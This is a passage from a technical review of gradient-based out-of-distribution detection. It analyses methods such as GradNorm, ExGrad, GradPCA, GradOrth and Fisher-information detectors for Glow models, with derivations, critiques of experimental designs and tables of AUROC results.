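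They could not explain why multiplying by the feature size made VarSum worse. VarSum apparently had almost no influence on how the product ranked images. On iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, the product scored 0.748, 0.787, 0.729 and 0.729, while the feature size alone, in Huang and colleagues' experiment, scored 0.743, 0.787, 0.728 and 0.728. As defined, VarSum ranges from 0.001 to 1 with 1,000 classes, so it should have a large influence. The code probably subtracted the output term from a large constant instead of from 1. VarSum would then be nearly the same for every image, and the product would rank images by feature size. If so, the table doesn't show how VarSum performs in a product.

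ExGrad scored 0.694 on ImageNet, below every output score in the table. A bug isn't needed to explain the low score, because ExGrad's two factors counteract each other on ImageNet, as they do for the predicted-class target.

### BatchGrad and the need for new features

Lee and AlRegib explained gradient scores in terms of the changes a network would need to represent an unfamiliar image. Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis and object that the gradient for one image shows only how to change the output for that image. A network can make that one output uniform without new features, because the change can have any effect on its predictions for other images.

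Igoe and colleagues designed a score called BatchGrad to test whether missing features explain the success of gradient scores. It works like ExGrad, except that the loss also includes one training image from each class with its correct label. They reasoned that lowering this combined loss requires a real mapping from images to classes. If missing features were the explanation, BatchGrad should work better with the gradients of all layers than with those of the last layer, because the earlier layers compute the features. Instead, its average AUROC over the six pairs was 0.787 for all layers and 0.925 for the last layer.

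This evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages, because nearly the whole difference comes from the two pairs with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. The all-layer version scored 0.505 and 0.502 on those pairs, which is about chance. On the other four pairs, both versions averaged 0.93. ExGrad computed over all layers scored 0.921 and 0.918 on the same two CIFAR-10 pairs, so gradients of all layers are useful for that network, and adding the training images must have destroyed the signal.

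Another problem with the design is that the norm gets smaller when the test image and the training images need opposite changes to the weights, even though this is when fitting all of them together is hardest. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the training images add a vector to the test image's gradient, and opposing vectors partly cancel. In the last layer the training images made little difference, with BatchGrad's six results all within 0.011 of ExGrad's. This is probably because the network already classifies its training images with near certainty, so their gradients are close to zero.

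The simpler comparisons are better evidence against the hypothesis. Extending the gradient from the last layer to the whole network raised ExGrad's average from 0.925 to 0.926 and lowered GradNorm's from 0.906 to 0.892. On ImageNet, GradNorm lost 5 points. If unfamiliar images could be detected by the features they lack, including the layers that compute features should have helped. Lee and colleagues nonetheless repeated the hypothesis in 2023.

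### A score that should be zero

One of Igoe and colleagues' scores averages the one-hot gradients, weighted by the model's own probabilities, and then takes the norm. This score is algebraically zero for every image, yet its AUROC averaged above 0.7 and ranged from 0.595 to 0.839 across individual dataset pairs. Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, called the same score NEGrad and got AUROCs from 0.30 to 0.73. The two groups also disagree about whether in-distribution or OOD images score higher. For a network trained on SVHN with CIFAR-10 as OOD, Igoe and colleagues measured 0.730 over all layers and Wang and Ji measured 0.303.

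Rounding is the most likely cause. A computer stores each probability and gradient entry with limited precision, so terms that should cancel exactly leave a tiny residue. This residue tends to be larger when the cancelling terms are larger, and the size of those terms differs between familiar and unfamiliar images. A detector can therefore rank images fairly well by rounding errors alone, but the ranking would depend on the software and the network. Density curves of these residues could look well separated on a log axis. Norms many orders of magnitude smaller than the network's other gradient norms would indicate this problem.

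### Replies to the critique

Wang and Ji give the fullest defense of using gradients. They grant that gradient scores often do no better than simple measures of the output. But they want to measure epistemic uncertainty, the model's lack of knowledge, and they argue that output measures mostly capture ambiguity in the data. Their score, REGrad, changes ExGrad by weighting each class by the square root of its probability, giving deeper layers more weight, and averaging the gradients over slightly altered copies of the image.

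Their results for a CIFAR-100 network are the strongest evidence that gradients can help. With SVHN as OOD, ExGrad's output term alone had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, while ExGrad reached 0.80 and the full version of REGrad 0.88. With LSUN as OOD, the output term fell to 0.42, against 0.77 and 0.79 for the gradient scores. This network's probabilities contain almost no information about whether an input is familiar, and its gradients clearly contain more.

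That something could still be the feature size. Wang and Ji didn't test the size of h, either alone or multiplied by the energy score, so their comparison can't show that the gradient was necessary. Their GradNorm results are some evidence for feature size. They report an AUROC of 0.107 for GradNorm on CIFAR-100 against SVHN because they take a large norm to mean that an image is unfamiliar, whereas Huang and colleagues intended it to mean that the image is familiar. With the sign corrected, the AUROC is 0.893, slightly higher than REGrad's. The corrected values on their other seven pairs run from 0.72 to 0.89, and REGrad scores higher on all of those. Much of REGrad's reported lead over GradNorm is due to the reversed sign.

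Wang and Ji also tested whether earlier layers help. For a network trained on SVHN with CIFAR-10 as OOD, REGrad scored 0.902 with all layers weighted equally, 0.882 with the last layer only, and 0.907 with their preferred weighting. This disagrees with the ImageNet results for GradNorm, where the last layer alone did best. But the output term alone, which needs no gradient, scored 0.897 on the same pair, so adding the whole network's gradient improved the score by at most 0.01.

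Their theoretical argument concerns small random changes to the weights. If a network is unsure what it knows about an image, such changes should alter its prediction a lot. They prove that ExGrad is an upper bound on the expected change, measured by KL divergence, but the proof expands the divergence only to first order, and the first-order term contains the same weighted average of gradients as NEGrad, which is always zero. The inequality is true but empty. Expanding to second order, for independent normal noise with variance σ² on each weight, gives

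expected divergence ≈ (σ²/2) Σp_k ‖∇log p_k‖²

where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm. This is a version of ExGrad with squared norms, which Igoe and colleagues had also tested (0.919 for the last layer and 0.921 for all layers). So the link between gradients and sensitivity is real. In the last layer, the formula reduces to

(σ²/2) × ‖h‖² × Σp_k(1 − p_k)

According to this formula, an image with larger features is more sensitive to noise and should count as less familiar. On ImageNet, familiar images tend to have larger features, so an accurate measure of sensitivity can still detect unfamiliar images poorly.

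Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) defend gradient norms on similar grounds in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. They approximate the variance of a predicted probability p across the weight settings that fit the training data. If those settings scatter equally and independently in every direction, this variance is proportional to the squared norm of the gradient of p. They treat p(1 − p) separately, as the uncertainty that comes from ambiguous data. ExGrad's output term is the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, so by their account ExGrad multiplies a measure of ambiguity by a feature size.

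The separation is less clean in the last layer. With two classes, the squared gradient norm there is 2‖h‖²p²(1 − p)², so the gradient again adds only the feature size to the predicted probability. Grünefeld and colleagues use all the weights, which can contain more information. On small artificial problems, the rank correlation between their estimate and slow but accurate reference calculations ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. They deliberately did not test the method on OOD detection. They did use it to predict whether language models had answered questions correctly. The estimate that combines both kinds of uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and was near chance on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

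### Information and convenience

Igoe and colleagues are right that the last-layer gradient contains no information beyond h and p. This follows from the algebra, so no experiment could overturn it. Wang and Ji's results don't contradict it, because they concern the whole network. The argument doesn't cover every use of gradients, however. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* uses gradients from networks that generate images and have no softmax layer over classes, so those gradients can't be reduced to h and p in the same way.

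Whether the gradient is a convenient way to combine h and p depends on the loss. With a uniform target, Huang and colleagues got a product that needs no tuning and worked well on ImageNet. But using the predicted class as the target gives a useless score on SUN, and using the model's own probabilities gives ExGrad, which did worse on ImageNet than its output term alone. A researcher still has to test which gradient to use, and could spend the same effort testing combinations of h and the logits directly.

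Later methods still use gradients that reduce to short formulas. *GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) places an artificial "OOD" point among the features and computes the gradient of a loss with respect to that point's position. The norm of this gradient equals the probability that the image belongs to the artificial point, and h determines both that probability and the gradient's direction. *GROOD* compares the whole gradient vector with those of training images, so it uses the gradient to rearrange the features before measuring distances.

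A density plot of GradNorm values can't show whether two groups differ in feature size, in confidence or in both. It can also hide a difference if these two factors move in opposite directions, as they seem to for the SVHN network and MNIST digits. Plotting the log of each factor beside the log of the norm shows which of them separates the groups, and it takes no extra passes through the network.

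## Does the direction of the gradient add to its size?

A norm keeps only a gradient's size, so two images can have the same norm even if their gradients would change entirely different weights. For the last layer, a short formula shows what the norm leaves out. Write e = p − q for the class errors of one image, and e′ and h′ for the errors and features of another. The inner product of their gradients (multiply matching entries and add up the results) is

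(e · e′) × (h · h′)

Dividing the dot product of the two gradients by the product of their lengths gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This similarity equals the cosine similarity of the errors times the cosine similarity of the features.

In the earlier three-class example, the familiar input had h = (2, 1, 0), and the unfamiliar input with the confident prediction had an h of size 4. Their errors point in the same direction under the uniform target, so the cosine similarity between their gradients depends only on the features h. It is 0.99 if the unfamiliar h is (3, 1, 0) and 0 if it is (0, 0, 4). The gradient norm is 4.9 in both cases, above the familiar input's 3.4, so the norm doesn't help detect the unfamiliar input, but the direction does in the second case.

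A researcher can plot direction by projecting the gradient onto a few chosen directions. Each projection gives one number per image and can have its own density curve. This avoids estimating a density for the full gradient, where a KDE fails.

### From millions of weights to a few hundred numbers

Wu and colleagues project the gradient of the whole network, which has 11.17 million entries for their ResNet-18:

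1. Compute the gradient of the energy loss, which is minus the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities.
2. Subtract the average gradient of the training images, then divide each entry by a measure of how much it varies across them.
3. Find a small set of directions from the training gradients.
4. Project each test gradient onto these directions.

Wu and colleagues left out the division in step 2 for two of the four CIFAR-10 networks because the scaling values contained many infinities.

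In step 3, the covariance matrix of the gradients would have more than 10^14 entries, too many to store. Power iteration finds the matrix's main directions without storing it. The program starts with random directions, repeatedly multiplies them by the matrix using passes over the training data, and keeps them at right angles to each other. Finding 200 directions took 14 hours on four graphics cards. Averaging the gradients of each class took about 20 seconds and gave ten directions, one per class.

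Class averages are a reasonable shortcut because gradients of the same class point in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity between a test image's gradient and its class average was 0.47 on CIFAR-10 and 0.45 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to the closest training examples, reached an average AUROC of 94.6% with the ten class averages, 94.9% with ten principal components and 96.3% with 200. The same detector reached 95.8% on the network's ordinary features, which don't use gradients, so it did better with these than with ten gradient directions of either kind.

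### Which projection to plot

Wu and colleagues plot density curves for the 9th and 11th dimensions on CIFAR-10 and the 1st and 999th on ImageNet. The OOD values leave the ID range only on the later dimensions. A researcher who plotted only one dimension on CIFAR-10 could therefore conclude that gradients separate the groups if it was the 11th, or that they don't if it was the 9th.

This pattern is likely with principal components. ID gradients vary most along the leading components, so the ID curve there is wide and OOD values easily fit inside it. ID gradients hardly vary along later components, so an unusual value stands out. This explanation may not apply to ImageNet, where Wu and colleagues used class averages. Unless they sorted the averages, the 999th dimension is the average gradient of the 999th class on the list.

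The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, since a direction and its opposite describe the same axis. If the OOD values spread equally to both sides of the ID peak, the raw projection has an AUROC of 0.5, even if the curves look very different. The distance from the centre of the ID values would be a better score. Picking the dimension with the clearest gap out of 200 also means using the OOD test data to design the plot.

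The share of the gradient's length that lies outside all the chosen directions avoids this choice. It depends only on direction, because doubling a gradient doubles both the part outside and the whole. For the ResNet-18 with 200 principal components, the share averaged 0.08 over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 0.87 over 1,000 SVHN house numbers. These averages don't show how much the two groups overlap. The share would suit a density plot well, though, because it gives one number per image. Wu and colleagues thought it required too much computation for a detector. But if the directions are at right angles to each other, a program that already has the gradient and its projection can calculate the share from their lengths using Pythagoras' theorem, with little extra work.

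They also measured how far each test gradient lies from the nearest training gradient, after scaling all gradients to the same length:

| Space | CIFAR-10 test images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1.32 | 1.87 |
| 200 dimensions | 0.49 | 1.84 |

The figures are probably squared distances, because the centred training gradients average zero, so no gradient can point away from all of them and the unsquared distance to the nearest one can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. If the figures are squared, projection raises the cosine similarity between a familiar image and its nearest training image from 0.34 to 0.76, while for OOD images it stays below 0.1. Projection therefore helps mainly by removing variation that familiar images don't share.

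### Why familiar gradients might fill only a few directions

*GradPCA* bases its detector on neural tangent kernel alignment, a pattern observed in trained networks. The kernel is a table of the inner products between the gradients for every pair of inputs. As a classifier trains, entries for pairs from the same class tend to grow large compared with entries for pairs from different classes. In the ideal case, all images of a class have the same gradient, so the gradients of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images span at most ten dimensions.

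The method first turns the network's logits into a single output, such as their average, and uses the gradient of that output, not of a loss. It computes the average gradient of each class and subtracts the overall average. Principal component analysis on these class averages needs only a C × C table of inner products, however many weights the network has. The score of a test image is

s = length of the projected gradient / length of the gradient

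after subtracting the overall average from the gradient. This is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the space that the components span. Familiar images should score close to 1.

*GradPCA* also proves a condition under which an input must be OOD. Let g(x) be the gradient for input x, and S the average of g(x)g(x)ᵀ over the in-distribution. Suppose g(x) has a nonzero component v orthogonal to the column space of S. The average of (v · g)² over ID inputs is vᵀSv, which is zero, so v · g is zero for almost every ID input. But v · g is positive at x. If the gradient is continuous there, v · g is also positive for all inputs close to x, so the in-distribution gives that neighbourhood zero probability and x is OOD.

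In practice, S has to come from data. If the estimate is off by at most ε, and the true S has rank C with smallest non-zero eigenvalue λ, an input is certainly OOD when

s² < 1 − 2ε/(λ − ε)

The threshold is 0.78 when the error is a tenth of λ and falls to 0 when the error is a third of λ, where the theorem can't certify any input. Real gradients may be too far from the ideal case for the guarantee to apply. In Wu and colleagues' network, ten principal components missed a large part of the familiar gradients, though the rescaling of the entries may have weakened the alignment.

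The guarantee also doesn't mean that an input with a score of 1 is familiar, because an unfamiliar input can have a gradient in the space that ID gradients span. If ID gradients span every direction that gradients can take, all inputs score 1 and the detector can't tell them apart.

### In the last layer, the direction comes from the features

By default, GradPCA uses only the weights of the last layer. *GradPCA* describes the single output as the largest logit in one place and the average logit in another. With the average, the derivative with respect to the weight W_kj is h_j/C for every class k, so the gradient is C identical copies of h/C. Principal component analysis on the class-average gradients is then the same as on the class-average features, and the result does not depend on p. With the largest logit, the gradient is h in the predicted class's row and zero elsewhere, so the score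 roughly measures how closely h aligns with the average features of that class.

One of the paper's arguments for gradients is that they occupy a much larger space than features, which makes familiar ones harder to imitate. This can't apply to the default version, because an input that imitates a familiar h also has the familiar gradient. The larger space only takes more memory. *GradPCA* estimates up to 7.5 GB for the ImageNet directions. If the output is the average logit, the rows repeat, and storing a single copy would take about 8 MB.

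Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023), in *GradOrth*, use the features more openly. They pass a few training images per class through the network, collect their feature vectors and apply singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis. They keep enough directions to retain 97% of the total squared length. For a test image, they project the last-layer gradient onto these directions and take its L2 norm, with a small value indicating an OOD input. Since the gradient is the product of e and h, the score is

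L2 size of e × L2 size of the projected h

This is the L2 version of GradNorm's formula, except that it counts only the part of h that lies in familiar directions. Projecting h onto those directions shortens it by about 1.5% for a typical familiar image. If half of an unfamiliar image's squared feature length lies outside those directions, the projection lowers its score by 29%.

GradOrth seems to perform much better than GradNorm. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Behpour and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 96.3% for GradOrth and 87.3% for GradNorm. The best detector that works on activations, ASH-S, reached 95.1%. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the figures were 92.8%, 88.8% and 90.0%, in the same order. GradOrth uses the L2 norm and GradNorm the L1 norm, but Huang and colleagues found that L2 made GradNorm worse, so the gain is unlikely to come from the norm alone and more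 likely comes from the direction of h.

*GradPCA* reimplemented GradOrth, because no official code was available, and got less consistent results. The average AUROC was 90.3% on one ImageNet network and 66.1% on another. The familiar directions may be much less useful in some networks than in others, or the reimplementation may differ from the original.

ElAraby and colleagues take the gradient with respect to their artificial OOD point, not the weights. They build this point by mixing the hidden features of training images, and their loss depends on the distances from h to the point and to the average features of each class. The gradient is

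p_OOD × (unit vector from the artificial point towards h)

where p_OOD is the probability that the image belongs to the artificial point. The final score is the distance from this gradient to the nearest training gradient, so it could use size and direction together. But suppose every training gradient has a norm below 0.05. A test image with p_OOD = 0.6 is then between 0.55 and 0.65 away from all of them, whichever way its gradient points. The direction only matters if some training images have sizeable gradients of their own.

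*Gradient Short-Circuit* finds that OOD gradients are concentrated in fewer feature coordinates, which is also a property of their direction. The gradients (6, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) have the same L1 norm, but the largest coordinate accounts for 60% of the first and 20% of the second. Directly before a linear last layer, this share depends only on the predicted class. In earlier layers, it also depends on which units the image activates, so it could differ between two images with the same prediction.

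### Comparisons with feature-based detectors

*GradPCA* compares its default version with two detectors that use features on the same networks. These are average AUROCs in percent:

| ID data and network | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | GradPCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained ResNetV2-50 | 98.95 | 98.43 | 95.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 94.06 | 90.43 | 92.85 |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained ResNetV2-50 | 92.19 | 90.71 | 94.01 |
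| ImageNet, pre-trained ResNetV2-101 | 72.97 | 74.72 | 82.10 |
| ImageNet, ResNetV2-50 | 61.31 | 43.59 | 90.22 |
| ImageNet, pre-trained vision transformer | 88.37 | 88.29 | 91.42 |

"Pre-trained" means that the network first learned from a larger collection of images. All three detectors depend on h alone, so the table compares three ways of using the features and can't show that gradients contain any information beyond them. It suggests that the angle to the class averages is a good measure on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour detector may have been at a disadvantage there because it searched only 10,000 training images, about ten per class.

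GradPCA also has clear failures. On the pre-trained ResNetV2-101, its FPR95 was 83% on Places and 75% on SUN. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set, its AUROC was lower than the nearest-neighbour detector's on both networks, by 2.3 and 3.0 points. *GradPCA* also reports results from training the same network ten times with different random seeds. The average AUROC varied only from 86.2% to 89.8%, but the FPR95 on SVHN ranged from 37% to 65%, so two equally accurate copies of a network could produce different density plots.

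### What earlier layers add

Only methods that use weights before the last layer can draw on information beyond h and p. Wu and colleagues' method is one, and they tested several detectors on both the features and the projected gradients of the same ImageNet networks. One of these, ReAct, cuts off unusually large feature values before computing the energy score. The average AUROCs in percent, features first and gradients second, were:

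| Network | Energy | ReAct | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.1 / 93.1 | 93.3 / 95.5 | 85.3 / 87.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 86.6 / 87.5 | 88.8 / 90.2 | 51.0 / 82.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.7 / 86.4 | 90.3 / 91.2 | 47.1 / 74.1 |
| Vision transformer | 93.2 / 94.1 | 92.0 / 95.7 | 84.1 / 84.5 |

Gradients do better than features in eleven of the twelve comparisons. But the two largest gains are over a nearest-neighbour detector that performed at chance level on the features. The energy and ReAct comparisons also change the classifier as well as the input. The feature versions use the network's own last layer, while the gradient versions use a new linear classifier that Wu and colleagues trained on the projected gradients. Training a new classifier on h as well would have made the comparison fairer.

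The large gain on ResNet-50 comes mostly from one dataset, Places. With gradients, both energy and ReAct separated Places from ImageNet perfectly (AUROC 100%, FPR95 0%). No other network in the test came close to a perfect result on Places. On SUN, which also consists of scene photographs, the energy score's FPR95 on ResNet-50 was 67.5% with gradients, worse than with features. A difference in how the program processed the images, or a numerical error, seems a more likely explanation for the perfect result than the one Wu and colleagues give, that Places and ImageNet differ greatly in gradient space. Without Places, ReAct's average AUROC on ResNet-50 is 93.8% with features and 93.9% with gradients, and its FPR95 is slightly worse with gradients (30.7% against 29.8%).

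On CIFAR-10, gradients beat the nearest-neighbour detector on features by only 0.5 to 0.6 points of AUROC for three of the four networks, and by 3.9 points for MobileNet-v2. For near-OOD images from CIFAR-100, gradients reached 91.5% and features 90.5%. Adding the two scores raised the result on the usual CIFAR-10 test from 96.3% for gradients alone to 96.8%, so each probably contains a little information that the other lacks.

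Behpour and colleagues found that using all layers instead of only the last one lowered GradOrth's average AUROC from 92.82% to 91.70% on CIFAR-100, and from 96.31% to 95.23% on ImageNet with ResNet-50. However, their all-layer score is an unweighted average of the projections in every layer, so uninformative layers can obscure the contribution of useful ones.

*GradPCA* tested one block of layers at a time, and some blocks clearly beat the last layer. For the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the third of its four blocks reached an average AUROC of 96.4%, compared with 92.9% for the last layer. For the pre-trained network, the fourth block was best, at 98.0% compared with 96.0% for the last layer. These gains are the best evidence that gradients from earlier layers are useful, but the best block is hard to choose in advance. On the ResNet-34, the second block scored 54% and the first 44%. On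 CIFAR-100, one unit of the pre-trained network's third block reached 97.2% and the next unit only 83.0%. Researchers can identify the best block only from OOD test results, which they wouldn't have for a new kind of input.

Even a good result from an earlier block doesn't show that the gradient is necessary, because the block's activations, which are part of its gradient, might separate the images just as well on their own. Comparing gradients with activations from the same block would settle this, but the block-by-block tests cover only gradients.

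### Pictures made with t-SNE

Wu et al. and ElAraby et al. both illustrate their methods with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. In Wu et al.'s plot, the ID gradients form clusters apart from the OOD points, much as the features do. ElAraby et al. describe a clearer separation in gradient space than in feature space.

Distances in a t-SNE plot are unreliable. t-SNE sets a separate scale for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which expands tight clusters and shrinks loose ones. The gap between two clusters is also a poor guide to their real distance, and a different random start or neighbourhood setting can change the arrangement. If ElAraby and colleagues' ID gradients are all close to zero, t-SNE would still spread them across a large part of the plot.

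A t-SNE plot isn't a density estimate either, because crowding on the page doesn't measure how densely the gradients lie in the original space. A KDE of the plotted coordinates would only describe the layout. The axes have no units, so a threshold on them has no meaning, and standard t-SNE can't place a new image without rearranging the others. To calculate error rates from a plot, a researcher can instead plot a distance or angle measured in the original gradient space, such as the share of each gradient that lies outside the familiar directions.

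## Can the estimated density serve as the detector?

The plots so far compare two density curves to illustrate a score, but a single density can also serve as the detector. A researcher fits one curve to the gradient norms of in-distribution inputs and flags a new input if the curve is low at its norm. *OOD-RL-Bench* includes a KDE detector of this kind, which scores an input x as −log(f̂(x) + ε). A high score indicates an OOD input, and the small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite when the density is zero.

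Fitting this detector takes no OOD data, and it flags norms that are too high as well as norms that are too low. Take the earlier digits, whose rescaled log norms follow a normal curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The density falls equally on both sides of 2, so the detector ranks inputs by their distance from 2. If the OOD inputs have the same spread, the results are:

| OOD inputs | Norm: AUROC | Norm: FPR95 | Density: AUROC | Density: FPR95 |
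|---|---|---|---|---|
| all around 0 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| half around 0, half around 4 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| all around 4 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.48 |

The density detector does equally well in all three cases. But if OOD inputs always have smaller norms, it does worse than a plain threshold, because half of its false alarms come from the upper tail, where there are no OOD inputs.

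### Likelihoods that are too high

Researchers developed two-sided detectors mainly for generative models such as Glow. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that likelihoods alone can't identify images like the training data. A Glow network trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers from SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, so a detector that flags low likelihoods would tend to flag the CIFAR-10 images instead. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) used the likelihood as a familiarity score for this pair in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and got an AUROC of 0.064.

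Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that high-dimensional geometry could explain why out-of-distribution inputs can have high likelihoods. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. A standard normal distribution with that many dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all its samples lie about 55 units away, give or take 2. An input at the centre has a higher likelihood than any of these samples, yet the distribution would practically never produce it.

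They therefore flag a batch of images if its average log-likelihood is too far above or below the training average, and they set the threshold by resampling held-out images. For the CIFAR-10 network, this flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image SVHN batches, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. It failed for a network trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, because CIFAR-10 images received almost the same likelihoods as the faces.

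Morningstar and colleagues came closer to a KDE detector for gradient norms, although they used no gradients. They fit a one-dimensional KDE to each of several statistics of the training images and score a new image by adding up its log densities. They set the threshold by choosing how many held-out images to reject. For Glow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and the two terms that add up to it. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose to 0.973. For CelebA against CIFAR-10, it was 0.861, compared with 0.404 for the likelihood and 0.634 for a single-image version of the typicality test. The CIFAR-10 images had ordinary log-likelihoods but unusual combinations of the two terms. On the near-OOD pair of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the AUROC was only 0.569.

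The log of a last-layer gradient norm is also a sum of two parts, the log feature term and the log output term. In the three-class example, the familiar input had a feature term of 3 and an output term of 1.133 under the uniform target. An input with terms of 12 and 0.283 would have the same norm of 3.4. A KDE of the norm couldn't flag this second input, but separate KDEs for the two terms might.

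### Gradient norms and the Fisher information

In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Sam Dauncey and colleagues fitted densities to gradients instead. One reason they give is that the likelihood depends on how an image's colours are encoded. Converting an image from red-green-blue values to hue, saturation and brightness adds a term to its log-likelihood. For 20 CIFAR-10 images, the conversion changed the log-likelihood by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per colour value, while the average for CIFAR-10 differs from that for SVHN by only about 1.1 bits. The added term doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it disappears from the gradient.

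A gradient's plain length has its own problem, since some weights always have larger gradients than others. The Fisher information matrix F corrects for this. Write g for the gradient of an image's log-likelihood, arranged as a column. F is the average of ggᵀ over images that the model generates, and the corrected squared length is

gᵀF⁻¹g

With a single weight, the formula divides g² by its average, F. Because the average of g is zero, the result is a squared z-score. With many weights, F also corrects for correlations between their gradients.

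Statisticians call g the score, and the formula is the test statistic of the score test, which C. R. Rao introduced in 1948. If the weights are maximum-likelihood estimates and the data come from the model's distribution, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per weight. A value far outside the expected range suggests the data come from a different distribution. But the approximation relies on summing gradients from many observations, so it may not hold for one image.

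For a Glow network with 44 million weights, F would take up about 7,700 terabytes. Dauncey and colleagues therefore treat each layer separately and replace its part of F with a multiple of the identity matrix. The statistic then becomes the squared L2 norm of the layer's gradient, up to a constant. They justify this with samples of F in which the diagonal entries were about five times as large as the others. This is weak support because, with 50 weights, each row has 49 off-diagonal entries, whose absolute values could add up to about ten times the diagonal entry.

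The chi-square link makes the log norms roughly normal and also predicts how much they vary. A chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom has mean k and standard deviation √(2k), so its relative spread is √(2/k). For a layer with 10,000 independent weights, the log norms would have a standard deviation of only 0.014. Real gradient entries are correlated, so the spread can be much wider.

The detector works as follows:

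1. Train the generative model and keep some familiar images out of training.
2. For each held-out image (or batch), compute the gradient of the log-likelihood and the log of the squared L2 norm in every layer.
3. For each layer j, fit a normal curve to these log norms, with mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j.
4. For a new image with log norms s_j, add up the negative log densities over the layers.

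The result, apart from a constant, is

S = Σ_j (s_j − μ_j)²/(2σ_j²)

and a high S indicates an OOD image. The detector therefore adds up squared z-scores, over 1,353 layers in the case of Glow. It uses normal curves, not KDEs, and it uses every layer, not only the last.

Adding log densities assumes that the layers are independent, but Dauncey and colleagues found strong correlations between neighbouring layers. If the layers were independent, the sum of squared z-scores for familiar images would average 1,353 with a standard deviation of 52. Correlation widens the spread, so the threshold should come from held-out images rather than a chi-square table.

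They also tried combining the layers' p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. This gave an average AUROC of 0.79 over 20 dataset pairs, compared with 0.85 for the densities. Almost half of this difference comes from one pair, ImageNet32 (reduced ImageNet images) against the traffic signs of GTSRB, where the AUROC was 0.45 with p-values and 0.997 with densities. For extreme values, −log p is about half the squared z-score, so the two versions should rank extreme images similarly. Rounding tiny p-values to zero might explain such a large difference.

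Kwon and colleagues also start from the Fisher information, but they constrain the direction of an autoencoder's gradients during training. Dauncey and colleagues prefer to use the size of the gradients, because gradients from familiar inputs average to zero in a well-trained model and so have no consistent direction.

### One image or five

The Glow results depend heavily on whether the detector scores images one at a time or in batches of five:

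| Training data | OOD data | AUROC, one image | AUROC, five images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet32 | SVHN | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet32 | CelebA | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet32 | GTSRB | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet32 | CIFAR-10 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Networks trained on SVHN, CelebA or GTSRB did much better on single images, with AUROCs of at least 0.91. Over all 20 pairs, the average AUROC was 0.852 for one image and 0.969 for five, compared with 0.726 and 0.845 for the typicality test.

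An AUROC of 0.30 means that the detector usually scored a celebrity photograph as more typical of ImageNet32 than an ImageNet32 image. This can happen if the OOD norms lie in the middle of a wide ID curve. In one dimension, two normal curves with the same centre would give this AUROC if the OOD curve had half the spread of the ID curve. Reversing the score would help here but would make the detector miss OOD inputs in the tails.

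Batches help partly because the detector adds the gradients of the five images before taking the norm. Gradients from familiar images point in different directions and partly cancel, but those from unfamiliar images may share a component that adds up. Suppose the average squared norm of a single image's gradient is 1 for both kinds of image, and a shared component contributes 0.2 of that for unfamiliar images and nothing for familiar ones. The sum of five gradients then has an average squared norm of 5 for familiar images and 25 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.8 = 9 for unfamiliar ones.

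This works only if a batch contains several OOD images of the same kind. If 1% of inputs are OOD and arrive in random order, about 5% of batches contain an OOD input, and nearly all of those contain just one. Batches make more sense when similar inputs arrive together, such as frames from one camera.

Dauncey and colleagues' plots make detection look easier than it is for single images. Their introductory plot shows single images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only for two layers they selected as highly informative. Their main plots show randomly selected layers of networks trained on CelebA, but with batches of five images. The appendix repeats these plots for all five training sets, and the researchers acknowledge cropping out large parts of the OOD distributions to keep the plots legible. The cropped values may lie far from the in-distribution ones, in which case the plots understate the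 separation, but readers can't calculate error rates from what remains.

The advantage over typicality was also smaller for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. For single images, the average AUROC was 0.73, against 0.70 for typicality. With a variational autoencoder that generated poor images, the average was 0.54. For batches of five, the autoencoder's table has the same figures as the diffusion model's, probably by mistake.

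*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) tests a single image another way, using a generative model that converts the image into noise. Unfamiliar images become noise that is atypical in ways the likelihood doesn't capture. The detector tests for this, needs no OOD data and controls the false-alarm rate.

### Partly trained models

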